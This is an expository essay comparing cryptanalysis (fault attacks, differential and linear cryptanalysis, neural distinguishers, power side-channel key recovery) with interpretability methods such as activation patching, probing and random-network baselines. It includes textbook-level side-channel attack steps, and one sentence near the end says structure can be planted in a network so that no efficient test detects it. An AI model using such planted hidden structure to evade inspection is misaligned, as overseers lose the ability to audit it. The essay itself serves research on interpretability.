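Biham and Shamir (1997) applied fault analysis to block ciphers in *Differential Fault Analysis of Secret Key Cryptosystems*. The attacker has the device encrypt the same message twice and causes an error near the end of one encryption. The two runs are identical up to the error, so the difference passes through only the last few steps. Only some values of the last round key are consistent with the difference the attacker sees. About 200 faulty ciphertexts were enough for DES, the American standard before AES. An earlier *Research Announcement* reports that triple DES, which encrypts three times, needs essentially the same number. The rounds that make ordinary differential attacks hard come before the error, so they don't protect the key.

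Papers on patching usually trace it to causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for working out how a cause produces its effect, rather than to fault attacks. The parallel with fault attacks is an inference from the fact that both procedures run a computation twice, change an intermediate value in one run and learn from the difference in output.

The parallel is closest in Biham and Shamir's November 1996 draft, *Differential Fault Analysis: Identifying the Structure of Unknown Ciphers Sealed in Tamper-Proof Devices*. Fault attackers normally know the algorithm and want the key, but Biham and Shamir assume that the cipher itself is unknown. They conclude that in most interesting cases an attacker can use faults to work out its structure, including the S-boxes and the round functions. This is much closer to what interpretability researchers want to do with a network, although a cipher's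 structure is far more regular.

Fault injection and activation patching differ most in the value they insert. A fault attacker usually gets a random error with little control over it, while a patch inserts the exact value that the component produced for another prompt. Some early patching experiments were closer to fault attacks because they added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt's key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar word and found that the two methods gave conflicting results. In GPT-2 XL, noise made the middle layers look two to five times more important for recalling facts than swapping did. In the indirect-object circuit, noise made one duplicate-token head look harmful under two of three measures, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words, partly because they suspect that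 noise disrupts the model's normal workings.

### Two components that need each other

Researchers usually patch one component at a time, which can mislead them when one component's effect depends on another. Suppose a network's output is A × B, where components A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring either one alone leaves the output at 0, so neither seems to matter, but restoring both returns the output to 1.

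Damaging works better when the output needs both components, because setting either one to 0 in the clean run makes the output 0. It fails when one component is a backup for the other, because the output is still 1 if either component is 1. Heimersheim and Nanda call these cases AND gates and OR gates.

We can detect both kinds of dependence by running all four combinations and calculating

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

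where f(1,0) is the output when A is 1 and B is 0. The result is zero if the components simply add up.

| Output | f(0,0) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A × B (AND) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A or B (OR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Patching in both directions would detect an AND gate or an OR gate, but not every combination of the two. Consider a behavior that requires both A and B, where each has a backup that can replace it. Restoring any one of the four components has no effect, because the other half of the AND is still missing. Damaging any one has no effect either, because the other component in its pair still works. A researcher who tested all four separately, in both directions, would conclude that none of them matters.

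Cryptanalysts have used the same calculation since 1994, when Xuejia Lai defined higher-order differences for ciphers and Lars Knudsen used them in attacks. An ordinary difference compares two outputs, f(x) ⊕ f(x ⊕ a). A second-order difference combines four:

f(x) ⊕ f(x ⊕ a) ⊕ f(x ⊕ b) ⊕ f(x ⊕ a ⊕ b)

For single bits, adding and subtracting are both exclusive-or, so this is the four-point formula again. A third-order difference combines eight outputs, and each further order doubles that number. The degree of a function is the largest number of input bits it multiplies together, and each further difference lowers the degree by at least one. If every output bit of a weakened cipher has degree 7 or less, combining the outputs for a suitable set of 2⁸ inputs gives zero for every key. A random function would rarely do this. Knudsen showed that the method can break ciphers that resist ordinary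 differential attacks.

The cryptanalyst takes these differences over inputs, while the interpretability researcher would take them over components. The cryptanalyst can also stop at an order set by the cipher's degree, but nobody knows a comparable limit for a language model. Testing every combination of just the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit would take 2²⁶ runs, about 67 million, for each pair of prompts.

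### Interactions in GPT-2

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, a June 2026 paper by Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, applies the four-point calculation to real attention heads. It takes the method from epidemiology, where researchers use it to study, for example, how the effect of alcohol on an infection depends on age. One of the two "components" is a single head and the other is everything that bypasses it. The result, which they call the interaction, is exactly the gap between the two directions of patching:

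effect of damaging = effect of restoring + interaction

They measured this on 1,000 pairs of prompts for the indirect-object task. In each corrupted prompt, three unrelated names replaced Mary and John. Restoring one name mover alone, head 9 in layer 9, raised the logit difference by 2.575. Damaging it alone lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, because the interaction was −2.281. This head ranks first when heads are ranked by the effect of restoring them, but twelfth when they are ranked by the effect of damaging them.

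Duplicate-token heads and the heads that assist them show the opposite pattern. Damaging them affects the output, but restoring them has almost no effect. The corrupted prompt contains neither Mary nor John, so information about which name is repeated can't help the name movers copy "Mary". All nine of these heads rank in the top 26 by the effect of damaging them, but only one does by the effect of restoring them.

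The correlation between the two rankings was 0.51 over all 144 heads, and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. It was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt just swapped the names. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction shrinks when the two prompts produce similar activations, and vanishes when the later layers respond linearly to the change. However, using similar prompts can make the damaging method miss heads in the circuit. With swapped names, it leaves all four of the circuit's induction heads out of the top 26, including one that ranks second with unrelated names.

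Groups of heads interact too. Knocking out the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while knocking out all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 once the circuit was gone, because those heads then favoured the wrong name. No list of separate scores for heads could predict this. To account for such effects, Vaidvanathan and colleagues add up interaction terms for every pair, triple and larger group of components. Each term is an alternating sum over subsets, which is the version of Lai's higher-order difference for ordinary numbers, although they don't make that connection.

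The sign of a head's interaction suggests what the head does but doesn't settle it. Heads that others can replace typically have negative interactions. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers also had negative interactions, and they contributed about the same whether or not the name movers were working. Tests on artificial models are no guide either. Of 129 small transformers that researchers compiled from hand-written programs as benchmarks, 99 had no interaction at all, so a patching method can do well on these models without having to handle interactions.

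### What single patches leave open

If head A feeds head B, patching them separately may be insufficient for another reason. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, November 2026) starts from the fact that patching A doesn't control B, because B recomputes its output from the new value of A.

Suppose head B copies head A, and both are 0 in the clean run. One theory is that the output is a + b, and another is that it is a + b + 5a(b − a). If the researcher patches A to 1, B also becomes 1, and both theories predict an output of 2. If the researcher patches B to 1, A stays at 0, and both predict 1. Whatever the patched value, the extra term is zero, because either b = a or a = 0. The predictions differ only if the researcher sets both heads at once. With A at 1 and B held at 0, the first theory predicts 1 and the second predicts −4.

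Kadu and colleagues work out how many theories patching can miss in this way. If heads feed each other linearly and the possible theories are polynomials of degree 3 or less, patching one head at a time can't detect 30% of the dimensions of that class with two heads, and 71.4% with five. If there are normalisation steps between heads, only more complicated terms can go undetected, and if an attention calculation chooses between two positions, no polynomial terms can.

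Unlike in the idealised cases, patching one site at a time always had some sensitivity to the kind of interaction that the theory picks out, across 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. But in 171 of the runs, the interaction was more than ten times as visible, measured by its mean square, when both sites were patched together. This result describes the sensitivity of the experiment and doesn't show that the models contain such interactions. Some randomly chosen interactions also reached ratios near ten, which makes the comparison less striking. Kadu and colleagues did the analysis after they had collected and inspected the data.

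To find out whether an interaction is really there, they propose a four-point test:

T(u,v) = Y(u,v) − Y(u,0) − Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)

Y(u,v) is the logit difference when u and v replace the outputs of heads A and B, and a 0 in either position means that the head keeps its clean output. Patching B alone gives Y(0,v), but patching A alone doesn't give Y(u,0), because B's output also changes unless the researcher holds it at its clean value. The test therefore needs two extra runs for each pair of values.

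Kadu and colleagues applied it to the S-inhibition heads and name movers of the indirect-object circuit, and the interaction was tiny. In a typical run, changing an S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by 2.62% of its usual size, although the largest single deviation in a typical run was 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts, with the criteria fixed in advance, also found small interactions in all eight sentence templates. They still call the result exploratory because a planned comparison with heads outside the circuit failed, as most of those heads' values were too close to the computer's rounding error.

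The large interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found in the same circuit don't necessarily contradict this result, because the two experiments measure different things. Kadu and colleagues fixed the name mover's output, so their test covers only how the rest of the model combines the two heads' outputs. It excludes the main way S-inhibition heads are thought to work, which is by changing what the name movers attend to and therefore copy. Vaidvanathan and colleagues let later heads recompute, and they also changed the whole input. The two results are consistent if heads in this circuit interact mostly by changing what other heads write, and much less through how their outputs combine afterwards. Neither paper tests that explanation directly.

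### States that no input produces

Fault attackers don't need to check whether the disturbed state could occur naturally. For a given key, every round of a block cipher is reversible, so any state at any round comes from exactly one plaintext. If a fault flips a bit of the state in round 9, the device continues as if it had been encrypting a different message.

Activation patching may put a neural network into a state that no text would produce, for example by combining a head's output for one sentence with everything else from another. This can happen because the network's layers are generally not reversible, and the activations that real text produces may fill only a small part of the available space. The model's response to such a patch might reveal little about how it normally works.

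In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) build a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third and does not depend on the first, so the third unit carries the information.

A researcher could now patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, replacing only the sum of the first two units. The sum becomes 5 and their difference stays 1, so the units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The patch uses that variation to change the second unit, which does affect the output but normally stays constant. The output is therefore 2×2 + 1 = 5, as the researcher would expect if the first two units carried the input to the output.

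Patching whole components avoids this problem, but researchers increasingly patch single directions within a layer, which they often find by searching for the direction with the largest effect. Makelov and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small, in a layer of neurons that plays no significant part in the indirect-object circuit. The direction they found reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later computation, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction they found in the main stream of activations between layers passed the same check, reducing the logit difference by 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the other name.

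Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the check to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the right answer, and the unit fails. Changes to the second and third units can cancel in the output, so the check counts much of the third unit's own direction as ignored. When that part is removed, the patch gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They also see the direction in GPT-2 as a failure to find any structure, because it changed the model's preferred name in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the logit difference is the fairer measure, because several components that each shift it by half could together change the answer.

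The reply seems to show that the check can reject a correct explanation. It doesn't remove the worry about unreachable states, since the patched toy network depends on a unit that no input switches on. Patching the third unit also creates a state that no input produces, (1, 0, 5), but the only value out of place is in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the good and bad directions swap roles if we describe the hidden layer in rotated coordinates. The distinction between them makes sense only if the original units are the right ones to use, which is often in doubt for a network.

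*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that unreachable states are common but that only some of them matter. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, even though both original points are on its edge. Grant and colleagues prove that patching single coordinates will eventually produce a point outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also measured a clear shift away from natural activations for three popular kinds of intervention.

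Such a shift is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later layers, but harmful if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive. In a small ReLU network that Grant and colleagues constructed, adding the average difference between two classes changes the answer from B to A. But for one of the two class B inputs, this happens only because the shift activates a neuron that is inactive for every natural input of either class. The experiment therefore seems to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses. A patch can also appear harmless in every context a researcher tests but change the model's behaviour in another.

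Grant and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural activations to the search for directions. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without making the patches less effective. They warn that this lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it, and they have no general test for which unnatural states are harmful. They advise reporting how much patched activations differ from natural ones and repeating the patch in many contexts.

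## Statistical distinguishers and comparison with random networks

The size of a patching effect, or any other sign of structure inside a network, is hard to judge without knowing what the same experiment would produce if that structure were absent. Cryptanalysts have a standard baseline, an ideal random system, and can calculate how much data they need to distinguish a cipher from it.

### The distinguishing game

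A random permutation, like a block cipher with a fixed key, gives every input block a different output block, but chance alone decides which input goes with which output. Cryptographers define the comparison as a game. A coin toss decides whether the investigator gets the cipher, with a random key, or a random permutation. The investigator submits queries, studies the outputs and answers "real" or "random". A method for choosing the answer is a distinguisher, and its advantage is

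advantage = P("real" | cipher) − P("real" | random permutation)

A distinguisher that returns "real" 90% of the time for the cipher and 5% of the time for the random permutation has an advantage of 0.85. A distinguisher whose result does not depend on the outputs it is given has an advantage of zero, however often it returns "real".

An advantage clearly above zero proves that the cipher has some structure that a random permutation lacks. The distinguisher might not identify that structure or help anyone find the key, but cryptographers still count it as a weakness if it takes much less work than trying every key.

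### Counting small biases

Linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993, is the classic way to build a distinguisher by counting. The attacker looks for an equation of the form

(some plaintext bits) ⊕ (some ciphertext bits) = (some key bits)

With a random permutation, the left side is 0 for about half of all messages. In a real cipher, the equation may hold with a slightly higher probability, 1/2 + ε, where ε is the bias. The attacker doesn't know the right side, but it is the same for every message encrypted with the same key, so the attacker only needs to count how often the left side is 0. A count well above or below half distinguishes the cipher from a random permutation, and the direction suggests whether the key bits on the right add up to 0 or 1.

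Over N messages, the bias shifts the count by Nε, while chance typically shifts it by about √N/2. The bias starts to stand out when Nε exceeds √N/2, so N has to be on the order of 1/ε², and halving the bias quadruples the number of messages needed. For a bias of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, N is 2²⁰, about a million messages. The bias then shifts the count by 1,024 and chance by about 512, so a careful attacker would collect a few million.

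Biases shrink quickly as a cipher repeats its rounds. Suppose an equation for a single round holds three quarters of the time, a bias of 1/4. If the rounds behave independently, chaining nine such equations gives a bias of 2⁸ × (1/4)⁹, or 2⁻¹⁰. Small biases can still be useful. In 1994 Matsui used them to recover a DES key from 2⁴³ (about nine trillion) known plaintexts.

In the earlier example of differential cryptanalysis, a few thousand pairs were enough to notice a difference that occurred once in a thousand pairs, because a random cipher would almost never produce it. Detecting a linear bias of the same size takes a million messages, because the equation already holds half the time by chance. The amount of evidence a finding needs depends on how often the same thing turns up by chance, and interpretability researchers often don't know that rate.

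### A neural network that attacks a cipher

Matsui's equations show where a cipher is weak, but a distinguisher can also work without anyone knowing why. *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis* (Gohr, 2019) presented a neural network distinguisher for Speck, a cipher that the US National Security Agency published in 2013. Gohr used the version with 32-bit blocks and reduced its 22 rounds to between five and eight.

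Gohr trained the network on ten million pairs of ciphertexts to tell two kinds of pairs apart. In about half of them, the "real" pairs, the two plaintexts differed in one particular bit, and in the rest they were unrelated. Gohr compared the network with a conventional method, which looks up the probability of the difference between the two ciphertexts and answers "real" if that difference is more likely than chance. The table below gives the accuracy of both methods and of a later method that uses no neural network, from *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* (Benamira, Gerault and colleagues, 2021). The advantage is calculated from the network's rates of right and wrong "real" answers.

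| Rounds | Difference table | Gohr's network | Network's advantage | Benamira and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 0.86 | 93.0% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0.58 | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 0.23 | 60.3% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% | 0.03 | – |

At eight rounds, the network is right only 1.4 percentage points more often than random guessing. By the 1/ε² rule, detecting this advantage takes roughly 5,000 pairs. The network doesn't output a key, but Gohr used it to build a key-recovery attack on 11 rounds, with an estimated time of 2³⁸ compared with 2⁴⁶ for the best earlier attack. Other researchers have since attacked 13 rounds. Gohr also published the trained networks in a repository called *deep speck*.

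The network did better than the table of differences, so it must have also been using other information. Gohr tested this by replacing the random pairs with real pairs in which both ciphertexts had been XORed with the same random value, which scrambles the ciphertexts but preserves their difference. Without further training, the network could still tell untouched five-round pairs from scrambled ones 70.7% of the time. The experiment showed that the pairs contained structure beyond their differences, but it did not identify that structure.

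### Working out what the network had learned

Benamira and colleagues started with the five-round pairs that the network scored as most likely to be real. They had generated the pairs, so they knew the keys and could decrypt each pair by two rounds. After this decryption, 12 of the 32 bits of the difference follow a fixed pattern in about 88% of real pairs. The network classified more than 99% of the pairs with this pattern as real, and these made up nearly all the real pairs it classified correctly.

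A network without the key can still get information about earlier rounds. Each round of Speck ends by combining the new left half of the block with the right half, and anyone can undo this step to recover the right half from one round earlier. The earlier left half depends on the key, but some of its bits are easier to predict than others.

To test their explanation, Benamira and colleagues built a distinguisher that uses no machine learning. It tries all 4,096 values of the relevant bits in the last round key, undoes one round with each, and looks up how common the resulting difference is in a sample of ten million pairs. If the average frequency is higher than it would be for random pairs, it classifies the pair as real. The distinguisher matched the network's accuracy at five and six rounds, and the two gave the same answer for 97.6% of five-round pairs. They would agree on only about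 87% if their errors were unrelated, so they probably use much the same information. At seven rounds the distinguisher is 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the network, so the explanation doesn't fully account for the network's accuracy there.

This is one of the more convincing explanations of a trained network, because other people can run it and compare its answers with the network's. It is better evidence of what information the network uses than of how the network processes that information, since nothing suggests that the network tries 4,096 keys. Benamira and colleagues also studied the processing and found that the first layer mostly computes simple combinations of the inputs, such as the difference between the two left halves. They replaced the later layers with probability tables and a set of decision trees. This version reached 92.3% at five rounds, but they needed the trained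 network to choose which bits the tables should cover.

More recent work also suggests that the first layer does something simple. *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026) reports a simplified version of the six-round network whose first-layer weights can take only three values. Only 8 of the 128 weights in that layer are nonzero.

### Candidates for a random network

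Cryptographers agree on the random alternative to a block cipher, but researchers have no agreed equivalent for neural networks, partly because "nothing to find" means something different for each claim. They instead randomise one part of an experiment and keep the rest, which gives what statisticians call a null model.

| Null model | What stays the same | What it suggests if the real result is clearly better |
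|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Architecture and input texts | Training contributed to the result |
| Random layers, trained word vectors | Also what the model has learned about single words | The trained layers contributed |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The result depends on the right labels, not just on the fitting procedure |
| Random direction | The network and its activations | This direction differs from most others |
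| Random circuit of equal size | The network and the number of parts | These parts do better than an arbitrary selection |

The choice of random baseline can reverse a conclusion. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. For each of 25 coordinates of BERT's activations, they collected the sentences with the highest values and asked annotators to look for a shared pattern. The annotators found one for 80% of the coordinates, 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences, and 82% of random directions. The coordinates therefore seem meaningful when compared with random sets of sentences, but not when compared with random directions. This is probably because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction resemble each other. The patterns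 are real, but they aren't evidence that a coordinate of BERT is a meaningful unit.

Shuffled labels and random directions also test different things. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes using both to test claims about how models explain their own answers. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole analysis shows whether the fitting procedure alone could produce the effect. Trying a random direction, drawn to match the statistical spread of the model's activations, shows whether any typical direction would produce it too.

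Comparison with random circuits can weaken the case for a proposed circuit. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a circuit of six attention heads in a network that classifies sprays of particles from physics experiments. With only these heads active, the network scored 0.953 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average for 200 random sets of six heads was 0.869, but eight of them (4%) did at least as well as the circuit. The network has 16 heads, which gives 8,008 possible sets of six. If 4% of those do as well, there are about 320 such sets. The circuit is better than most, but its score is weak evidence that it is the network's mechanism.

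The circuits that researchers had found in language models a few years earlier did better. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compared several with random circuits of different sizes. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small reproduced the model's behaviour more faithfully than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. So did a circuit for completing dates, such as the end of a war that began in 1973. But a circuit that outperforms random ones can still contain connections it doesn't need. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and half of those in the date circuit, with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model.

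Even after the null model is chosen, the result depends on what the researcher measures. *The Standardization Trap* (2026) compares models that make predictions from tables of data with 12 random copies of each. One measure of how the models combine the labels in their input ranged from 2.49 to 21.7 for the trained models and never exceeded 0.32 for the random copies. A simpler measure could not separate trained models from random copies in any of the eight settings where both were available. In cryptographic terms, the two measures are distinguishers for the same pair of systems, and only the first has a useful advantage.

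### The dead salmon argument

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because its methods often produce plausible findings on networks that nobody has trained. The paper proposes running the same analysis on the trained network and on a number of randomised ones. If k of B randomised networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

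p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

This is the probability of a rank at least this good if the trained network were another random one. With 20 random networks and k = 0, it is 1/21, or just under 0.05, so the test needn't take much compute.

The paper applies it to three kinds of probe. In the first experiment, a probe predicted from BERT's activations whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. When the probe predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The last experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and a probe for the latitude and longitude of places. The probe explained about 45% of the variation from the model's word vectors, before any layer had processed them. With random layers, this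 fell to about 38% by the last layer. The probe did better with the trained layers, and the difference was clear by the final ones. Someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the trained layers with information that was already in the word vectors.

Similar results exist for sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each direction is a feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and from randomised copies. A language model described each direction from the words that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the right words were marked in other examples. For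 the larger Pythia models, its scores were about the same whether or not the models had been trained.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. The randomised versions scored 0.87 for the quality of descriptions and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. The comparison slightly overstates how well random directions perform, because in one of the three versions the directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from their random starting points during training, which allows a good deal of learning in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions.

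Experiments that intervene on activations can also give positive results on random networks. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm and looks for a map between its variables and the network's activations. The network counts as implementing the algorithm if changing a variable and changing the matching activations have the same effect. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map exists between any network and any algorithm if the map's complexity is unlimited. The paper also reports maps that fitted the indirect-object task perfectly in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

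The proof doesn't apply if the map has to be linear, but then the researcher is assuming that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that the maps could become simpler as training went on. Researchers may therefore be able to distinguish trained networks from random ones by how complicated the map has to be, even when they can't do so by accuracy.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with random networks "a low bar". Several incompatible explanations may pass this test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found that different circuits could reproduce the behaviour of the same network. The dead salmon paper therefore also asks researchers to report how uncertain their explanation is and which alternatives remain. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

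### Real structure in random networks

A dead salmon cannot respond to photographs, so any apparent response in its brain scan must be an error. A random network, however, still processes its input. If two sentences share words, their activations will usually have something in common, whatever the network's weights, and a probe can correctly detect it.

Heap and colleagues note that their autoencoders trained on random networks might be describing something that is really there. Language already has a sparse structure, since any particular concept appears in few sentences, and multiplying by a random matrix preserves this kind of structure. Their experiments with small artificial networks suggest that random layers may even increase it. When they gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the descriptions did little better than chance, so the scores for random networks seem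 to depend on information about words.

Random layers can also be a working part of a mechanism that researchers would want to explain. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze a transformer's internal layers at random values and trained only the parts that turn symbols into vectors and vectors back into symbols. These transformers solved all of the paper's four algorithmic tasks perfectly. In one task, modular addition, the number vectors formed circles, as they do in fully trained networks. Training shaped those vectors, so the result doesn't show that a fully random network can add.

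Whether a positive result on a random network is an error therefore depends on the claim. Both networks' activations can contain information about parts of speech, but the claim that the model learned to work out parts of speech holds only if the trained network does better than the random one. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, describes its random-weight models as "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Comparing trained models with them shows what training adds to the architecture and the fitting procedure, and a high score for the random-weight models doesn't invalidate the method.

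The autoencoder results also look more encouraging on another measure, which showed a difference between trained and random networks that the average description score did not show. Heap and colleagues counted how many different words activated each direction. In random networks, directions tended to respond to one word or a few, in early and late layers alike. In trained networks, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas.

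### Failing to find a difference

A successful distinguisher proves that two systems differ, but an unsuccessful one shows only that a particular test, with a given amount of data, did not find a difference. Benamira and colleagues tried to train neural distinguishers on a miniature version of AES with 32-bit blocks, and the networks learned nothing significant. Cryptographers would not call the miniature cipher secure on that basis. Similarly, the film-review probes failed to separate BERT from its random copies, but this does not rule out that BERT has learned something about sentiment.

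This matters most when a claim passes because a test finds no difference. One of Shi and colleagues' stricter tests checks whether a circuit and the full model outperform each other equally often, and another checks whether the model's performance without the circuit is unrelated to its normal performance. A circuit passes if the test detects no departure from the condition being checked, so passing is easier with less data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests miss a real departure. All four circuits from trained models failed the first test, so it was evidently sensitive enough to detect their departures. The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, passed the second test, but that result is harder to interpret because the test may have missed a real departure.

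Cryptographers also rely on failures to distinguish, but only after long public scrutiny. An interpretability study usually tries a few methods on a network that nobody else has examined in the same way. More effort would not always help, because under standard cryptographic assumptions some kinds of structure can be planted in a network so that no efficient test can find them.

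## Side-channel leakage compared with probing

A distinguisher for a cipher needs only inputs and outputs, but a side-channel attacker also takes measurements while a device runs the cipher. Side-channel attacks are therefore closer to probing, in which researchers train a small model on a network's activations. Both the attacker and the researchers try to infer an internal value from data they collect during the computation.

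### From a power trace to a key byte

A trace is a series of measurements, for example of the power a chip card draws from moment to moment during one encryption. The power depends slightly on the data, and attackers describe this dependence with a leakage model. *Impedance vs. Power Side-channel Vulnerabilities* (2024) uses one of the most common:

L = a·HW(m) + b + n

L is the measured power and m is the byte the chip is processing. HW(m), the Hamming weight, is the number of 1s in m. The constants a and b depend on the device, and n is noise. The byte 00000111 has a Hamming weight of 3, so processing it should use slightly more power than processing 00000001.

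In the first round of AES, each S-box output is S(p ⊕ k), where p is a byte of the plaintext and k a byte of the key. An attacker who knows p can work out this output for each of the 256 possible values of k. *Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016) credits Brier and colleagues with the usual way of choosing between them:

1. Record traces for many known plaintexts.
2. For one guess of k, calculate the S-box output for every plaintext and count its 1s.
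3. Calculate how well these counts correlate with the measured power, separately for each moment in the trace.
4. Do the same for the other 255 guesses and keep the guess with the strongest correlation at any moment.

The table below shows a small example with the real AES S-box and invented power measurements, for a chip whose key byte is 8.

| Plaintext byte | Measured power | Count if k = 0 | Count if k = 3 | Count if k = 8 |
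|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Correlation with power | | 0.42 | −0.72 | 0.998 |

The guess of 8 predicts the power well because the chip computed those bytes. With only four traces, some wrong guesses would also fit by chance, so real attackers collect more. They then repeat the attack for the other key bytes. The shortest AES key has 16 bytes, which makes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses in all, compared with 2¹²⁸ for guessing the whole key at once.

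The attack also depends on predicting the right internal value. In *Power-Based Side-Channel Attack for AES Key Extraction on the ATMega328 Microcontroller* (2022), the attackers first tried the S-box output and found no useful correlation. They then tried the S-box input, p ⊕ k, and narrowed 11 of 15 key bytes down to two candidates each. They could not tell the two candidates apart because replacing k with 255 − k flips every bit of p ⊕ k. A byte with n ones becomes a byte with 8 − n ones, so the correlation changes only its sign. With more traces of better quality, predicting the S-box output gave them every key byte, so the chip had presumably been leaking that value from the start.

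### Practising on a copy

The attack above is a direct attack, which uses only the target device and an assumption about how it leaks. In a profiled attack, the attacker also uses a copy of the device. *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (Gammell, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual set-up. The attacker runs the copy with keys and plaintexts of their own choosing, so they know every internal value, and trains a model to predict one of those values from the trace. They then apply the model to traces from the target.

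A profiled attacker doesn't need to assume that power depends on the number of 1s. In *Machine Learning-Based AES Key Recovery via Side-Channel Analysis on the ASCAD Dataset*, Poudel and Rahimi (2025) sort traces into 256 classes, one for each possible S-box output. The attacker can then work out the key byte from the output and the plaintext byte. According to *It's Not Just a Phase* (Karayalçin, Krček and Picek, 2025), direct attacks may need millions of traces to break a real product, while a profiled attack that has been well trained on a copy may need only one.

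Karayalçin and colleagues also point out that a profiled attack is ordinary supervised learning: practising on the copy is training, and attacking the target is testing. A probe is supervised learning too, so we can extend their comparison:

| | Profiled attack | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Power traces | Activations |
| Value to predict | S-box output, for example | A word's part of speech, for example |
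| Source of the right answers | A copy with known keys | Annotated texts |
| What obscures the value | Measurement noise and unrelated activity | Unrelated information in the same activations |
| What the investigator wants | The value itself | To know whether the network represents and uses it |

The last row makes the biggest difference to how each field judges its results. An attacker is satisfied with any model that recovers the key, however it does so. A researcher who probes for parts of speech usually knows them already from the annotations, so the probe is useful only for what it reveals about the network.

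### Testing for leaks

A manufacturer could check a chip by trying every known attack on it, but the list of attacks keeps growing. Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2015), in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*, propose a cheaper test, which they first presented in 2011. It looks for any dependence on the data and doesn't try to find the key. In one version, the tester encrypts a single fixed plaintext many times and varying plaintexts many times, all with the same key. For each moment in the trace, the tester then compares the average power of the two groups, A and B:

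t = (mean_A − mean_B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

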